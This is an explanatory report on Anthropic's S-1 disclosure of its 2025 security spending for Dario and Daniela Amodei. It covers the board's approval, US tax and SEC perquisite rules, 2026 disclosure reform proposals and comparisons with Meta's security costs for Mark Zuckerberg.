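# Anthropic's $2.75 million security bill for Dario Amodei and the threats against AI executives

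## The filing, the company and the sums disclosed

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, spent $2,745,874 in 2025 on personal security for its chief executive, Dario Amodei. That was 4.2 times his salary for the year. Anthropic made the figure public on 26 October 2026, when it released its S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public.

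Lin (2026) was the first journalist to draw attention to the sum, in *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*, which the business magazine Fortune published on 29 October. Lin set it beside an estimate from the security firm Liferaft that digital threats (threatening messages and posts online) against AI executives and data centers had grown sevenfold from late February to May 2026. The sum is for 2025, while Liferaft's estimate and the incidents that made the news are from 2026.

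A day after Lin's report, the technology news site The Next Web published *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says* (Dina, 2026). Dina credited Fortune, checked the security costs against the filing and gave them to the dollar, along with more detail on Amodei's pay. The two reports agree wherever they overlap, but both rely on the same document, which gives Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is evidence only of careful copying.

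### The company and the people it protects

Siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei run Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, as Fortune (2026) noted in June. Dario is chief executive and a board member, and Daniela is president and chair of the board. They are two of seven co-founders, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so it must legally balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

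The third person in the disclosure is Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, who joined in 2024. Rao earned $720,250 in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Amodei made US$18 million last year* (2026). The $2.75 million spent on Amodei's security was nearly four times that amount.

Fortune put Anthropic's value at $183 billion in December 2025, at the end of the year the security figures cover. When those figures became public, the company was weeks away from a stock market value of more than $1 trillion.

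### How the spending became public

A private company in the United States generally doesn't have to disclose its executives' pay, and Anthropic was private until November 2026. To sell shares to the public, it had to file an S-1, which investors use to judge a company before they buy into it. An S-1 must include the company's accounts, a description of the business, a list of risks, and the pay of the top executives. That pay includes perquisites, which are benefits with a personal element, and the SEC counts protection in an executive's private life among them. Without the share sale, Anthropic would have had no reason to publish what it spends on guards.

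On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a draft S-1 confidentially, a procedure that lets SEC staff review the text before the public sees it. Reuters saw the prospectus, the part of an S-1 that investors read, and reported on 6 October that Dario Amodei had made $18 million in 2025 and Daniela Amodei $16.4 million. A company spokesperson declined to comment on the figures. The full document became public on 26 October.

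The SEC does not endorse the filings it publishes, and Anthropic states on the cover of the S-1 that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The company has a legal reason to report the figures accurately, because US securities law lets investors sue over material misstatements in a registration statement once it takes effect.

This filing took effect on 18 November. Trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November and the sale closed the next day, according to Anthropic (2026). Investors paid $83 a share, or about $93.5 billion before fees. About $91.6 billion of that went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold stock. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives a lower total of $81.3 billion because it leaves out the extra 147 million shares that the banks running the sale used an option to buy.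 That lower total was already a record, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. Bhuiyan (2026) reports in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* that the company was worth about $1.3 trillion after the first day's trading.

### The sums for 2025

The dollar amounts below come from Dina, except for the two rows marked as subtractions. The percentages are simple divisions.

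| Item | 2025 | Share of Dario Amodei's total pay |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, total pay | $17,958,298 | 100% |
| Salary | $654,167 | 3.6% |
| Mostly stock and option awards (by subtraction) | $13,293,490 | 74.0% |
| "Other compensation" | $4,010,641 | 22.3% |
| – of which personal security | $2,745,874 | 15.3% |
| – of which personal flights by private jet | $97,055 | 0.5% |
| – of which the remainder (by subtraction) | $1,167,712 | 6.5% |
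| Daniela Amodei, protection (not part of his pay) | $1,293,629 | n/a |

The "other compensation" column of the executive pay table covers everything except salary, bonus and equity, including perquisites. Security makes up about 68% of Amodei's total in that column.

The flights are listed separately from the $2.75 million, but Anthropic told investors that Amodei's security programme, the set of protective measures the board approved for him, requires him to travel privately. There is therefore a case for including the flights in the programme's full cost, which would bring it to $2,842,929. That is 4.3 times his salary and 15.8% of his total pay, barely different from the ratios without the flights.

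The $1,293,629 for Daniela Amodei covers personal protection, home security and transport. It is a little under half of her brother's figure and about 8% of the $16.4 million that Reuters reported as her total pay. Lin describes the measures for the siblings and their families as personal protection, home surveillance and cars with drivers. Neither reporter breaks down the sums, so it is unclear whether the difference in cost comes from personal protection, home security or transport.

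The siblings' protection cost $4,039,503 in total, excluding flights. That total is very close to the $4,010,641 in Dario Amodei's "other compensation" and easy to confuse with it. His "other compensation" covers benefits of every kind for him alone, and almost a third of it is not security.

### What the ratios measure

Both reports lead with the comparison that Amodei's security cost "more than four times his salary." The arithmetic is right, but the ratio depends as much on the salary as on the security. Salary was under 4% of what he received on paper in 2025, and a founder's salary can change for reasons unrelated to danger. Reuters reported that Anthropic doubled both siblings' annual salaries to $1.4 million in July 2026. The same security bill would be just under twice a full year's salary at the new rate.

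The share of total pay has a different weakness. About three quarters of the $17.96 million consists of equity awards and any bonus, and companies report equity awards at an accounting estimate of their value on the grant date. That estimate is a poor guide to what the shares are worth to Amodei now, whereas the security figure is money actually spent. A larger stock grant in 2025 would have lowered the 15.3% even if security spending had been the same.

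The plain dollar amount is therefore the most useful of these figures. It works out at roughly $7,500 a day, a very small cost for the company. A year's protection for both siblings equals about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, which was $1,382 million according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

### What the disclosure leaves out

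Neither press report explains the remaining $1,167,712 in Amodei's "other compensation". At other companies, this column can include retirement contributions, insurance premiums or tax reimbursements, any of which might account for some of the money. Without a breakdown, it should not be added to the security bill.

A larger gap is that Anthropic gave no figure for 2024, so, as Lin points out, it is impossible to tell whether costs rose sharply in 2025. Lin cites a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had maintained round-the-clock security since 2024, which means it had security costs that year too. Even the 2025 total may mix two levels of protection, because the board decided during that year that the Amodeis and their families needed more of it. If the extra measures began partway through the year, a full year of them would cost more than the reported sum, but no public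 information shows when they began.

The pay figures leave out Rao's protection because it began in 2026, after the period they cover. Anthropic has not disclosed its cost. The figures also exclude anything the company has spent on protecting the Amodeis in 2026, the year of the publicised threats, when the bill is most likely to have changed.

The sums cover only security benefits for two named people. They exclude the cost of guarding offices and other employees, which is an ordinary business expense and not part of anyone's pay. The press reports give no figure for that cost. In the filing's list of risks, Anthropic acknowledges that it has "experienced threats to employee safety". Lin notes that it does not say when, so the statement does not link the 2025 spending to any particular incident.

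### Later versions of the filing

An S-1 is a draft until the SEC declares it effective, and Anthropic revised this one at least twice. The sums above come from the first public version.

The first amendment came on 2 November. Rijo explains that such amendments usually answer comments from SEC staff or update the accounts, and that this one did the latter. It added third-quarter results for 2026, raised the company's stated commitments to buy computing power and added new wording about its AI safety framework. None of these changes concerned what executives received in 2025.

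A second amendment on 10 November set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, which ABC News' *Anthropic seeks $70 to $78 a share in new IPO filing* (2026) reported that day. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) identifies it as the second amendment, but this post on a small news site is not a reliable source for the pay section because its writers read only the cover and the summary of the offering. The final prospectus came after the shares had priced at $83.

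No correction to the 2025 security figures has come to light, and there is no obvious reason to expect one. As a listed company, Anthropic will have to report its executives' pay every year, and the disclosure due in 2027 should give figures for both 2025 and 2026. That would show for the first time how much the cost of the Amodeis' protection changed in a year. If Rao is still among the executives whose pay the company must itemise, the disclosure would also give the first figure for the cost of his protection.

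## How the security programme was approved and how it is taxed

Anthropic's board approved extra protection for Dario and Daniela Amodei in 2025. It relied partly on a security study, which is an assessment of the risks to an executive that a company commissions from a security firm. Dina and Lin both summarise the filing's account of the decision, and together their summaries give this sequence:

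1. A security firm studied the risks to both siblings during 2025.
2. The board weighed the study alongside rising media attention.
3. It found "bona fide business-related, heightened security concerns" linked to the siblings' roles.
4. It authorised more protection for them and their families.

Dina mentions one study and Lin mentions "security studies", so the firm may have assessed each sibling separately. Neither reporter names the firm.

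The board made its decision in the year after the December 2024 murder of Brian Thompson, chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *The backlash against Big Tech is getting violent* describes boardrooms across the country as rattled and executive protection as fast becoming a standard part of pay packages. No source links Anthropic's 2025 security study to the murder, but many boards were taking similar steps that year.

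The threats that made the news in 2026 came too late to influence the decision. Anthropic has acknowledged threats to its employees but has not said when they were made, so it is unclear whether the firm found threats against the Amodeis themselves or made a broader judgement about their growing prominence. Dina mentions a study for the siblings but not for Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, whose protection began later.

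### What the programme buys

Lin reports, in the filing's general terms, that the programme pays for personal protection, home surveillance, private cars with drivers and the private flights required for Dario Amodei.

Much of this protects the siblings and their families away from the office, unlike the company's general security. The lack of detail is useful because a fuller description would help anyone planning an attack.

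### Security that the sums leave out

Anthropic also has its own security staff. Daniel Boguslaw, an investigative reporter writing in The American Prospect, describes a Global Security Operations Center and a Global Safety, Intelligence, and Security team. The company advertised an intelligence specialist job on that team at $180,000 to $230,000 a year. Some of this work directly benefits executives, such as the operations center's warnings about disruption on a trip. But staff wages would not normally count as part of an executive's pay, so the full cost of keeping the Amodeis safe is probably higher than the disclosed sums.

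According to The Wall Street Journal, Anthropic has had round-the-clock security since 2024. This security is harder to classify because Lin's summary of the Journal's report does not specify whether it covers executives, offices or both. The disclosed sums should include any part that protected the Amodeis in their private lives during 2025, but not any part that protected offices. If executives already had this protection in 2024, the 2025 study justified increasing it.

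The guards at Anthropic's offices are a separate workforce, and the executives' figures don't include their cost. They work for staffing agencies such as Allied Universal, Securitas and GardaWorld, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). In August 2026 Allied Universal warned Anthropic that its guards might strike, and Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to stay home for two days. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Tells Staff to Work From Home* that the guards' union said it knew nothing about a strike.

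On 2 September, about 80 security guards and union representatives gathered in San Francisco and authorised a strike, according to Jones (2026), in *SF security guards for Big Tech authorize strike, demand living wage*. The 14,000 in the headlines is the number of guards the union represents. The guards complained of low wages, inadequate training, understaffing and a lack of family health care. At a rally, the union's president asked who could survive in San Francisco on $22 an hour. Thousands of guards across California walked out on 18 September, demanding a path to a $30 minimum wage, according to KQED's *Bay Area Security Workers Guarding Big Tech Offices Strike* (2026).

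### The tax rule that the board's wording resembles

The board's phrase closely resembles one in a US Treasury regulation, *26 CFR § 1.132–5* (2025), which excludes some protection from an executive's taxable income if there is a "bona fide business-oriented security concern". The similarity suggests that whoever drafted the board's finding knew the rule, but it is not evidence of how Anthropic or the Amodeis treated any of the costs for tax.

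Unless a specific exemption applies, an employer must report a benefit as the employee's income and withhold employment taxes on it, as the law firm Winston & Strawn explains in *Security studies can provide tax benefits and protect valued executives*. One exemption covers the "working condition fringe", a benefit whose cost the employee could have deducted as a business expense if they had paid for it. This includes a flight to a business meeting but not one to a holiday home, because personal travel is not deductible.

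Paragraph (m) of the regulation modifies this for transport. If an executive needs safer transport because of the job, the extra value security adds can be tax-free even when the trip is personal, but the trip's ordinary value stays taxable.

The employer must show "a specific basis for concern regarding the safety of the employee". A generalized concern is not enough. The regulation gives two examples of a specific basis:

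- a threat of death, kidnapping or serious bodily harm to the employee, or to a similarly situated colleague, because of their position with the employer
- a recent history of violent terrorist activity in the area where the employer provides the transport

Rising media attention, one of the reasons Anthropic's board gave, would probably fail this test by itself. The murder of another company's chief executive does not fit the examples neatly either, because the threat has to concern the employee or a colleague. But the examples are not exhaustive, and a company could argue that attacks on its competitors' leaders give it a specific reason to worry. The security study may also have recorded direct threats.

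A specific concern is required, but the employer must also have an "overall security program", and it can meet this second condition in two ways.

To qualify for a tax exemption, a security programme must protect the executive "on a 24-hour basis" at home, at work, on the commute and on business and personal trips. It must include a bodyguard-chauffeur trained in evasive driving, a specially equipped car, and guards, alarms or similar controls at the home and workplace. It must also include flights on the employer's aircraft "in appropriate cases". Protection at the office alone does not qualify. A company resolution requiring the executive to fly privately does not qualify either, so Anthropic's requirement that Amodei do so would not by itself secure any tax exemption.

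If an independent security consultant's study of the risks concludes that full 24-hour protection is unnecessary, the regulation treats the more limited protection that the consultant recommends as an overall programme. The study must rest on "an objective assessment of all facts and circumstances", its conclusion must be reasonable, and the employer must follow its recommendations "on a consistent basis". KPMG's *Mobility matters* adds that the consultant must tailor the study to the specific employee.

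The study replaces the 24-hour programme only if the consultant finds that the executive can safely do with less. If the consultant recommends full protection, the employer must provide it for the security to be tax-free. The measures Lin lists overlap heavily with those in a full programme, but the press accounts do not give the level of protection the firm recommended for the Amodeis.

A spouse or dependent child who rides in the same car or aircraft with the executive is covered automatically. For separate trips, the employer must meet the programme or study requirement independently for the family member. Daniela Amodei is an employee herself, so her brother's eligibility would not determine hers.

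Paragraph (m) is about transport, so it applies most directly to the cars, drivers and flights in Anthropic's programme. An employer may need to provide home surveillance to qualify, but the paragraph does not make its value tax-free. Under the general test, the tax treatment of home surveillance, or of a bodyguard who does no driving, depends on whether the employee could have deducted the cost.

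### A worked example

Suppose a company gives its chief executive a driver whose services are worth $200,000 a year, and the driver spends 30% of the time on the executive's personal trips. The company also provides a 2,000-mile personal flight on its jet, worth $30,000 at market price. These figures are hypothetical and unrelated to Anthropic's costs.

| Benefit | Taxable income without a qualifying programme | Taxable income with one |
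|---|---|---|
| Driver | $60,000 | $0 |
| Personal flight | $30,000 | $1,050 |
| Total | $90,000 | $1,050 |

If a driver's services are worth $200,000 and 30% of that is for personal use, the executive pays tax on $60,000 unless there is a qualifying security programme. Such a programme makes the full value tax-free, as long as the driver is trained in evasive driving and the executive would not have had a driver or bodyguard without the danger. If the driver lacks that training, the $60,000 remains taxable regardless of the rest of the programme.

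The regulation's shortcut for the flight, called the safe harbor, taxes the executive on a notional airfare and leaves the rest of the flight's value tax-free. The fare is twice a standard mileage rate multiplied by the distance, plus a fixed terminal charge. For 2,000 miles, at an assumed rate of 25 cents a mile and a charge of $50, it comes to 2 × $0.25 × 2,000 + $50, or $1,050. The company can instead calculate what comparable air travel would have cost without the security concern, but it has to show how the executive would have flown.

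At the top federal income tax rate of 37%, the executive would owe $33,300 without the programme and about $390 with it. The difference is often smaller in practice, because Treasury rules also let companies value ordinary personal flights by a mileage formula, which usually produces a value well below the market price.

The executive is still taxed on personal use of the car, but not on the value of its security features. In the regulation's example, a company provides a $40,000 armoured car that would be worth $25,000 without those features, and the executive is taxed on personal use as if the car were worth $25,000.

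The exemption also applies only to travel that raises a security concern. If the only concern is kidnapping abroad, an executive pays tax as usual on personal private flights within the United States. The same is true if a study recommends protection on the ground but not in the air. A company that follows only some of a study's recommendations can lose the exemption for the protection it does provide. In one of the regulation's examples, a consultant recommends security for all ground transport, but the company provides it only for the commute, so the value of the commute is taxable.

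### How good a safeguard the study is

The employer normally chooses the consultant and pays for the study. The regulation requires an "independent security consultant" but does not define independence for private companies or stop consultants from selling the guards or equipment they recommend. It sets stricter rules for how a government agency assesses its own employees. The official in charge must have independent authority and follow written procedures, which include estimating how long the protection will be needed.

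Some advisers promote these studies partly for their tax results. The security firm LaSorsa and Associates, in *Travel Risk Management & Secure Transportation Consulting*, offers "IRS 132.5 Assessments", named after the regulation. The law firm Winston & Strawn tells employers about the "very favorable provisions" that can make chauffeurs and private air travel tax-free. Neither firm has a known connection with Anthropic, and a study that saves tax can still be sound. But a consultant whose client wants a particular tax result has a reason to reach conclusions that qualify for it.

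Security firms also gain when executives are afraid. The Information reports that their business has boomed since the April 2026 attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. One technology founder told the publication that seeing more guards around his peers had made him wonder whether he needed more himself. Security spending can spread this way even when the person being protected faces no new threat.

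Anthropic's board is not fully impartial either, because Dario and Daniela Amodei both sit on it. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. Other directors might find it awkward to refuse the siblings protection that a consultant had recommended. The press accounts do not mention whether the siblings recused themselves, a normal precaution when directors stand to benefit.

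Outsiders can see that Anthropic reported a study and a board finding, and how much it spent, but they cannot read the study or compare its recommendations with the protection Anthropic provided. The Internal Revenue Service can check more, because an employer who claims the exemption must prove its case "to the satisfaction of the Commissioner", the head of the agency. But tax audits are confidential, so the public would not normally learn the result.

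Still, there are good reasons to take the board's finding seriously. Keeping the study secret protects the people it concerns, and investors can sue over material misstatements in the filing. Where a company relies on the tax conditions, its executives also cannot easily choose only the pleasant parts of a programme. An executive who wants tax-free flights, for example, may have to accept guards at home as well.

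The amounts also make it less likely that Anthropic's programme is mainly a way to provide luxuries. The private flights, which look most like a luxury, made up only 3.4% of the combined cost of Dario Amodei's security and flights in 2025. If their taxable value had equalled the reported $97,055, exempting all of it would have saved him about $36,000 in federal income tax, in a year when his total pay was almost $18 million. Cars with drivers are also a comfort, but their share of the bill is not public.

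The study and the board's finding are therefore reasonable evidence that the Amodeis needed some protection, but much weaker evidence that $2.75 million was the right amount, because nobody outside the company can compare the spending with the risks the firm identified.

It will also be hard to tell when the security is no longer needed. To keep the tax exemption, an employer must periodically check that the security concern still exists. In the regulation's example, a judge's family receives death threats during a three-month trial, and the agency responsible stops providing cars shortly afterwards, when it decides that the danger is over. The danger to the leader of a prominent AI company has no comparable end date. Anthropic's future pay disclosures may show whether spending falls, but the company need not disclose whether a fresh review of the risks was the reason.

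## Why the cost is reported as part of his pay

Anthropic reports the cost of Dario Amodei's guards in its pay disclosures because of a test the SEC set out in 2006, when it overhauled its executive pay disclosure rules (Item 402 of Regulation S-K). The test separates perquisites from business expenses. Under it, a company may have to report the cost of guarding its chief executive's home as compensation even if it has a sound business reason for doing so.

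### The perquisite test

A company works through up to three questions for each benefit, in order:

1. Is the benefit integrally and directly related to the executive's job? If so, it is not a perquisite, and the company can stop there.
2. Does the benefit have a personal element, even an indirect one? If not, it is not a perquisite.
3. Is the benefit available to all employees on the same terms? If not, it is a perquisite.

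The SEC interprets the first question narrowly. In one of its examples, a laptop passes if the executive has to be reachable by email to do the job. A guard at the office or on a business trip passes because the executive has to be there to work.

Security in an executive's private life usually counts as a perk. The SEC decided in 2006 that this includes security at home and during personal travel, according to the law firm Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins Highlights State Competition and Disclosure Reform* (2026). Cameras at a chief executive's house also protect the family, and they are useful even on days off. The third question, whether all employees receive the same benefit, rarely changes the result, because companies don't install cameras at every employee's home.

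A business reason makes no difference once a benefit has failed the first question. In its 2006 release, the SEC rejected the argument that safety is an exception, saying that personal flights are perquisites even if a company requires an executive to fly privately for security. Anthropic has this requirement for Amodei, but his personal flights still count as pay.

| Measure | Integral to the job? | Personal element? | Result |
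|---|---|---|---|
| Guard at the office | Yes | Not relevant | Business expense |
| Guard on a business trip | Yes | Not relevant | Business expense |
| Cameras at home | No | Yes | Perquisite |
| Driver for the commute | No | Yes | Perquisite |
| Guard on a family holiday | No | Yes | Perquisite |
| Private flight to a holiday, required for security | No | Yes | Perquisite |

Anthropic could therefore leave the cost of protecting Amodei at work out of the pay table. Some companies report an executive's whole security bill anyway, to avoid arguments about which costs are work-related. The press accounts don't specify which approach Anthropic took. If the disclosed sum covers only security outside work, the company spent more than that on his safety.

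The SEC has penalised companies that got the test wrong. In 2018 Dow Chemical paid $1.75 million to settle charges that it failed to disclose about $3 million in perquisites for its chief executive, including personal use of company aircraft. The SEC found that Dow had left out benefits because they had a business purpose, when it should have asked whether they were integral to the job. In 2020 the hotel company Hilton paid $600,000 for failing to disclose about $1.7 million in perquisites, mostly for travel. Neither case was mainly about guards, but the mistake Dow made would also lead a company to leave out home security.

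### Valuation and thresholds

Companies value perquisites at their incremental cost, the extra amount they spend to provide the benefit. If Anthropic hires a guard solely to watch an executive's house, the whole bill counts. If the staff of a security operations center that would exist anyway also monitor an executive's weekend trip, the extra cost may be close to zero. This is the main reason the wages of Anthropic's own security staff are probably not included in the disclosed sums.

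How much a company must reveal depends on the amounts:

- If an executive's perquisites total less than $10,000 for the year, the company can leave them out.
- From $10,000 upwards, the company must include them in "other compensation" and name each type, however small.
- If a single perquisite exceeds $25,000 or 10% of the executive's total perquisites, whichever is greater, the company must also give its dollar value and explain how it calculated the cost.

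The cost of Amodei's security was many times higher than every threshold, but the cost of his flights was well below the 10% one. Security and flights together came to $2,842,929, so his perquisites totalled at least that much and the 10% threshold was at least $284,293. The flights came to $97,055, so Anthropic had to mention them but apparently did not have to report their cost.

The same rules apply to the unexplained $1,167,712 in his "other compensation". They require a separate dollar figure for each large perquisite and for any other item in the column worth more than $10,000, so the notes to Anthropic's pay table should account for most of this money.

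Item 402 is also the reason Anthropic gave no figure for 2024. When a company goes public, it generally doesn't have to report pay for an earlier year if it was private for that whole year.

Newly listed companies that qualify as "emerging growth companies" can disclose less, but Anthropic was too big to qualify. The limit is $1.25 billion in annual revenue, according to the law firm Davis Polk in *SEC proposes to significantly reduce executive compensation disclosure for many public companies* (2026). Anthropic's revenue exceeded that in the third quarter of 2025 alone.

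### Pay for the SEC, but not for the tax authorities

Security spending can count as an executive's pay in an SEC filing even if it isn't taxable income. A genuine security concern can make part of the benefit tax-free, but it doesn't change the SEC's treatment if the benefit is personal. In 2006, the SEC explicitly told companies that an expense's tax treatment does not determine whether it is a perquisite.

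Suppose the company owns the jet used for the hypothetical personal flight in the tax example and spends $15,000 on fuel, landing fees and crew expenses for the trip.

| Purpose | Value of the flight |
|---|---|
| SEC pay table (incremental cost) | $15,000 |
| Taxable income with a qualifying security programme | $1,050 |
| Taxable income without one, at market price | $30,000 |

All three figures are correct for their purpose. The gap can be even wider for a driver, because the service can be entirely tax-free to the executive while the company reports the cost of every personal trip as pay. It would be a mistake to read the $2.75 million as income Amodei paid tax on, or as money he could have spent on something else.

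### The argument over whether security is pay

Companies have complained about this treatment for years, and the complaint gained force after the murder of UnitedHealthcare's Brian Thompson. Peter Chan, a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie, argued that public data has made chief executives much easier to track. "A CEO doesn't get to take off his hat" and become a private citizen outside the office, he said in an article republished by Fortune (2025). On this view, protection at home is a cost of having a prominent chief executive, and adding it to the pay table makes the executive look better paid than he is.

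The SEC held a roundtable on executive pay disclosure on 26 June 2025, where panellists discussed difficulties with perquisites, including the duty to report personal security, according to Goodwin's *SEC Submits Executive Compensation Disclosure Rulemaking for OIRA Review* (2026). The SEC received about 70 substantive letters and more than 1,000 form letters. The law firm Cooley proposed asking whether a benefit's primary purpose is to further the company's legitimate business objectives, instead of whether the executive needs it for the job. The Society for Corporate Governance, whose members advise boards, wanted the SEC to presume that a board's judgement on the matter was right.

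Either change would probably remove most of the cost of the Amodeis' protection from the pay table, since Anthropic's board has already found a business-related security concern. The Society's version would also give great weight to the judgement of boards that may include the protected executives, as Anthropic's includes both Amodeis.

Investors were more supportive of the current rules, although many found the pay tables repetitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). They have a practical reason to want perquisites disclosed. A private jet is safer than a commercial flight for some executives and more comfortable for all of them, and shareholders cannot tell which reason mattered more. If a company could classify any benefit with a security rationale as a business cost, shareholders could not tell when the rationale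 was weak.

Disclosure also makes it possible to track security spending over time. Glass Lewis, which advises shareholders on how to vote, calculated that median spending on chief executives' security in the S&P 500 rose 114% between 2019 and 2023. Its larger rival, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), lists "extraordinary perquisites" among the practices that can lead it to recommend a vote against a company's pay. A documented security study helps a company argue that its security spending is not extraordinary. By December 2025 the treatment of security payments was prominent enough for the law firm Covington to cover it in its guide for public companies, *Preparing for the 2026 Reporting Season in an Evolving Regulatory Landscape* (2025).

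The complaint about misstated pay is partly right, because guards are not a reward in the way a stock grant is, and a total that includes them can mislead. But the rule also requires the company to state the security cost separately, so readers can subtract the $2.75 million, which leaves about $15.2 million in reported pay for Amodei in 2025. A simple remedy would be to keep disclosing the security cost but exclude it from the total.

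That remedy would not satisfy companies that argue that publishing security costs could help an attacker. The required wording poses little risk, because a company can describe its measures as generally as Anthropic did, but the dollar amount is harder to disguise. A very low figure could suggest that an executive is poorly protected, and a sharp fall could suggest that protection has been cut back. This concern is most serious for executives who, unlike Amodei, have little security.

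Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, sided with the companies in a speech in Texas on 17 February 2026. He argued that executive security should not be treated as a perk and made the issue one of the agency's rulemaking priorities, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chairman Aims to Curtail Executive Security Disclosures* (2026). He complains more broadly that Item 402 has grown into a "Frankenstein monster", as quoted in Thomson Reuters's *SEC Nears Proposal to Scale Back Executive Compensation Disclosures*.

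### Two proposals in 2026

The SEC made two proposals in 2026 that would affect how Anthropic reports its executives' pay. They are easy to confuse because both would reduce disclosure.

The first, Release 33-11419, came on 19 May. WorldatWork (2026), an association for pay and benefits professionals, says it was one of two releases meant to encourage companies to go public and stay listed. It would sort public companies into two groups and let the smaller or newer ones disclose less, but it would not change the definition of a perquisite.

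A company would have full obligations only if it had at least $2 billion in publicly held shares and had reported to the SEC for 60 consecutive months. About 81% of public companies would have lighter obligations, but they account for only about 6.5% of the market by value of publicly held shares, according to figures in Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposal Would Significantly Reduce Executive Pay Disclosure* (2026). A newly listed company would have lighter obligations for at least five years, whatever its size, so Anthropic would have them until at least the end of 2031.

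Pay consultants expected a further rule on perquisites. After the May proposal, Kesner and Weinstein (2026) wrote in *Executive Compensation Disclosure Changes* that the treatment of executive security might still change. On 26 August the SEC sent a proposal called "Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform" to the White House office that reviews draft regulations.

The SEC published it under the same title on 13 November as Release 33-11455. This is the proposal that rewrites Item 402 itself. It would make three changes to perquisites:

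- **Definition.** A company would have more freedom to decide whether a benefit is a perquisite, as long as its decision was reasonable and made in good faith, according to the SEC (2026).
- **Threshold.** A company would have to report an executive's perquisites only if they reached $150,000 in total, up from $10,000.
- **Valuation.** A company would no longer have to use incremental cost. It could use another method, including the values it already calculates for income tax, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026).

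The SEC's summary of these changes does not mention executive security by name or announce an exemption for it, but the new freedom over definitions could have much the same effect. A board with a security study and a finding like Anthropic's could plausibly argue in good faith that protecting its chief executive at home is a business expense. Another board with the same facts could keep reporting the cost as pay.

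The higher threshold would not by itself keep Amodei's security bill out of the disclosure, because the bill was about 18 times the new $150,000 limit. But if Anthropic decided that security was not a perquisite, his $97,055 in flights would drop out of the disclosure too, unless his other perquisites brought the total above the limit.

The valuation change could also lower the reported figures. For the hypothetical flight above, a company that switched from incremental cost to the taxable value would report $1,050 instead of $15,000. Companies could choose different methods, which would make their spending harder to compare.

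Reactions to the proposal split much as they had at the roundtable. In *U.S. Chamber Commends SEC Executive Compensation Rulemaking* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called the proposal "long overdue" and argued that the existing rules had become too complex to give investors a clear picture. The watchdog group Better Markets objected that the SEC would cut information investors use to judge whether chief executives are overpaid, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog group says SEC plan would let companies hide executive pay details* (2026).

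### What Anthropic would have to disclose in future

The current rules were still in force in mid-November 2026, and Morrison Foerster advised companies to prepare their 2027 disclosures under them. The November proposal is very unlikely to affect the figures for 2026. According to the law firm's timetable, if the SEC adopted the proposal during 2027, companies with a calendar financial year could first use the new rules in 2028 and would have to use them from 2029.

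The May proposal could take effect sooner. Davis Polk thought final rules might come in late 2026 or early 2027, possibly in time for the 2027 disclosures. Those will cover 2026, the year of the publicised threats, so the timing could determine how much the public learns about Anthropic's response to them.

| | Current rules | May proposal alone | November proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives covered | Chief executive, finance chief and the three other highest paid | Chief executive and the two other highest paid | Chief executive and finance chief |
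| Dario Amodei | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Daniela Amodei | Yes, if among the three | Yes, if among the two | Not required |
| Krishna Rao | Yes | Only if among the two | Yes |
| Private security | A perquisite, with its own dollar figure if large | A perquisite, included in the total | Depends on the company's judgement |

Under the May proposal, Anthropic would follow the lighter rules that already apply to emerging growth companies. It would still have to include security in Amodei's "other compensation" and report two years of pay. But it would only have to identify the large items in that category, and the rules don't expressly require a dollar figure for each. Readers might learn that Anthropic paid for his security in 2026 without learning how much it cost.

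The May proposal would also free Anthropic from holding an advisory shareholder vote on executive pay. Shareholders would lose little in practice, because the vote is not binding and the founders have lasting control of the company through their special shares.

The cost of Daniela Amodei's protection is the figure most likely to go unreported under the November proposal. Anthropic could leave her out of the pay tables because she is president, not chief executive or finance chief, while Rao would stay in. Her protection made up about a third of the siblings' combined security cost in 2025.

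Her pay might still become public under Item 404 of Regulation S-K, which covers a company's dealings with its leaders' relatives. It can require a company to disclose what it pays a chief executive's sister if the pay tables omit her. That disclosure would not necessarily include a separate figure for security, and the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) would also amend Item 404.

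Anthropic could also choose to disclose more than the law requires. Morrison Foerster expects that investors and proxy advisers may keep asking companies to disclose a highly paid president's pay even if the rules no longer require it. A company that agreed would have to complete all three new pay tables for that executive, so it could not publish only the favorable figures.

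## How the bill compares with other companies' spending

Dario Amodei's security bill was very large by the standards of American business. More than half of the large companies that pay for executives' security spend less than $150,000 a year. But the bill was unremarkable among the biggest technology companies. In 2025 Meta spent about eight times as much on security for Mark Zuckerberg, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent about three times as much on security for Sundar Pichai.

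### Meta's bill for Mark Zuckerberg

Meta (2026) published its figures in its proxy statement, the document a listed company sends shareholders before their annual meeting. In 2025 it spent $8,498,301 on Zuckerberg's security at home and on personal trips, and $2,467,562 on his personal flights. It also paid him a $14 million allowance to further protect himself and his family.

| Costs included | Zuckerberg | Amodei | Ratio |
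|---|---|---|---|
| Direct security costs | $8,498,301 | $2,745,874 | 3.1 |
| Direct costs and allowance | $22,498,301 | $2,745,874 | 8.2 |
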